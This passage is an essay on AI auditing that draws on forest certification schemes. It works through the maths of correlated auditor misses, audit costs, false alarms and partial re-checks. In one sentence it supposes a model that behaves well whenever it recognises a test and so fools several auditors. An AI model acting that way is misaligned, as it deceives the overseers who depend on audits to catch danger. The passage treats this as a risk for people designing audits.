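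Both sides have changed their rules. In 2004, advisers to the British government judged that PEFC certificates proved timber was legal but not that it was sustainable. PEFC changed its rules, and the government accepted them the next year. In 2010, PEFC added stronger protections for workers and indigenous peoples. The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued that public comparisons between the schemes, in which FSC usually looked stricter, had pushed the industry's schemes to improve.

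FSC became more flexible in some respects. It had refused to certify plantations on land cleared of natural forest after 1994. In 2022, its members voted to move the date to the end of 2020, provided owners made up for earlier clearing. This may have been sensible, since the old date had shut out growers in countries that cleared their forests later, but it also made FSC available to more of the owners it was competing for. Although the two schemes' rules are now more similar, many environmental groups still consider PEFC the weaker one.

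According to a joint count by FSC and PEFC, 69 million of the world's 429 million certified hectares of forest (about 16%) had both certificates at the end of 2016. Their owners kept both, presumably because some customers asked for FSC and others for PEFC, and because the second certificate cost less than the sales it protected. One audit firm can often check a forest for both schemes in the same visit, and in Britain owners can use the same standard for both.

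Forest certification has therefore kept two labels and many audit firms. The labels' criteria overlap more than might be expected of rivals, but FSC relies on a single accreditor worldwide, while PEFC uses national ones. AI auditing could develop similarly if hospitals trusted one label and insurers another. However, a forest owner can prepare for two audits over several years, whereas an AI developer may change its model before the second auditor has finished.

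A forest with two certifications may also have been inspected by only one auditor. If that auditor walks through it once and fills in two forms, anything they overlook will be missing from both.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose each AI auditor misses a particular danger 20% of the time. If three auditors' mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they all use the same test and always fail together, all three miss it 20% of the time, and the second and third audits add nothing.

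Real auditors probably fall in between. Suppose that all their tests are unable to detect the same 10% of dangers, and that each auditor independently misses about 11% of the rest. Each still misses about 20% overall.

| Number of auditors | Independent mistakes | Half of each auditor's misses shared | Same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

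In the middle column, the figure stays at or above 10% however many auditors there are, so a different kind of test would help more than a fourth auditor.

Auditors can share a blind spot even if they design their tests separately. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all depend on OpenAI for records of what its models did in training, so a gap in those records could mislead all three. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could also fool several auditors. An auditor that examined the model's internal computations, as Goodfire does, might be harder to fool.

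Whether another audit is worth its cost depends on the damage it could prevent. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would cost $500 million if nobody found it, and an audit costs $800,000. The expected loss without any audit is $25 million. If auditors' mistakes are independent, a second auditor cuts the chance of missing the flaw from 20% to 4%, which is worth $4 million. A third cuts it to 0.8%, which is worth $800,000 and just covers the cost of the audit. If the auditors share half of their misses, the second audit is worth about $2.2 million and the third only about $250,000.

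The answer changes for a catastrophe. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, as in the insurance example, a third auditor would be worth about $4.9 million even if half of the misses were shared. All these figures assume that the developer fixes what the auditors find, which the Belfer Center's evidence makes doubtful. Even so, second opinions seem most valuable for frontier models, which the fewest auditors are able to assess.

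More auditors also raise more false alarms. Suppose, as before, that each auditor passes a safe model 90% of the time. If one failure is enough to block a sale, a single auditor wrongly blocks 10% of safe models and three independent auditors block 27%. A regulator could follow the majority instead, which would reduce wrongly blocked models to 2.8%. But it would then approve the 10.4% of dangerous models for which at least two of the three auditors missed the danger.

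Two auditors can also make demands that are hard to reconcile. P might fail a model because it answers questions about dangerous viruses, while Q, working for a hospital, fails it because it refuses a doctor's question about the same viruses. The developer could offer hospitals a separate version, but then both versions would need auditing.

A second AI auditor could check only part of the first one's work, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated a fifth of the readings. It could choose a few of the first auditor's conclusions and try to overturn them by other methods. If a full audit cost $800,000 and the partial one a quarter of that, the developer would pay $1 million instead of the $1.6 million for two full audits, and the first auditor would still have to expect that someone might check any part of its work.
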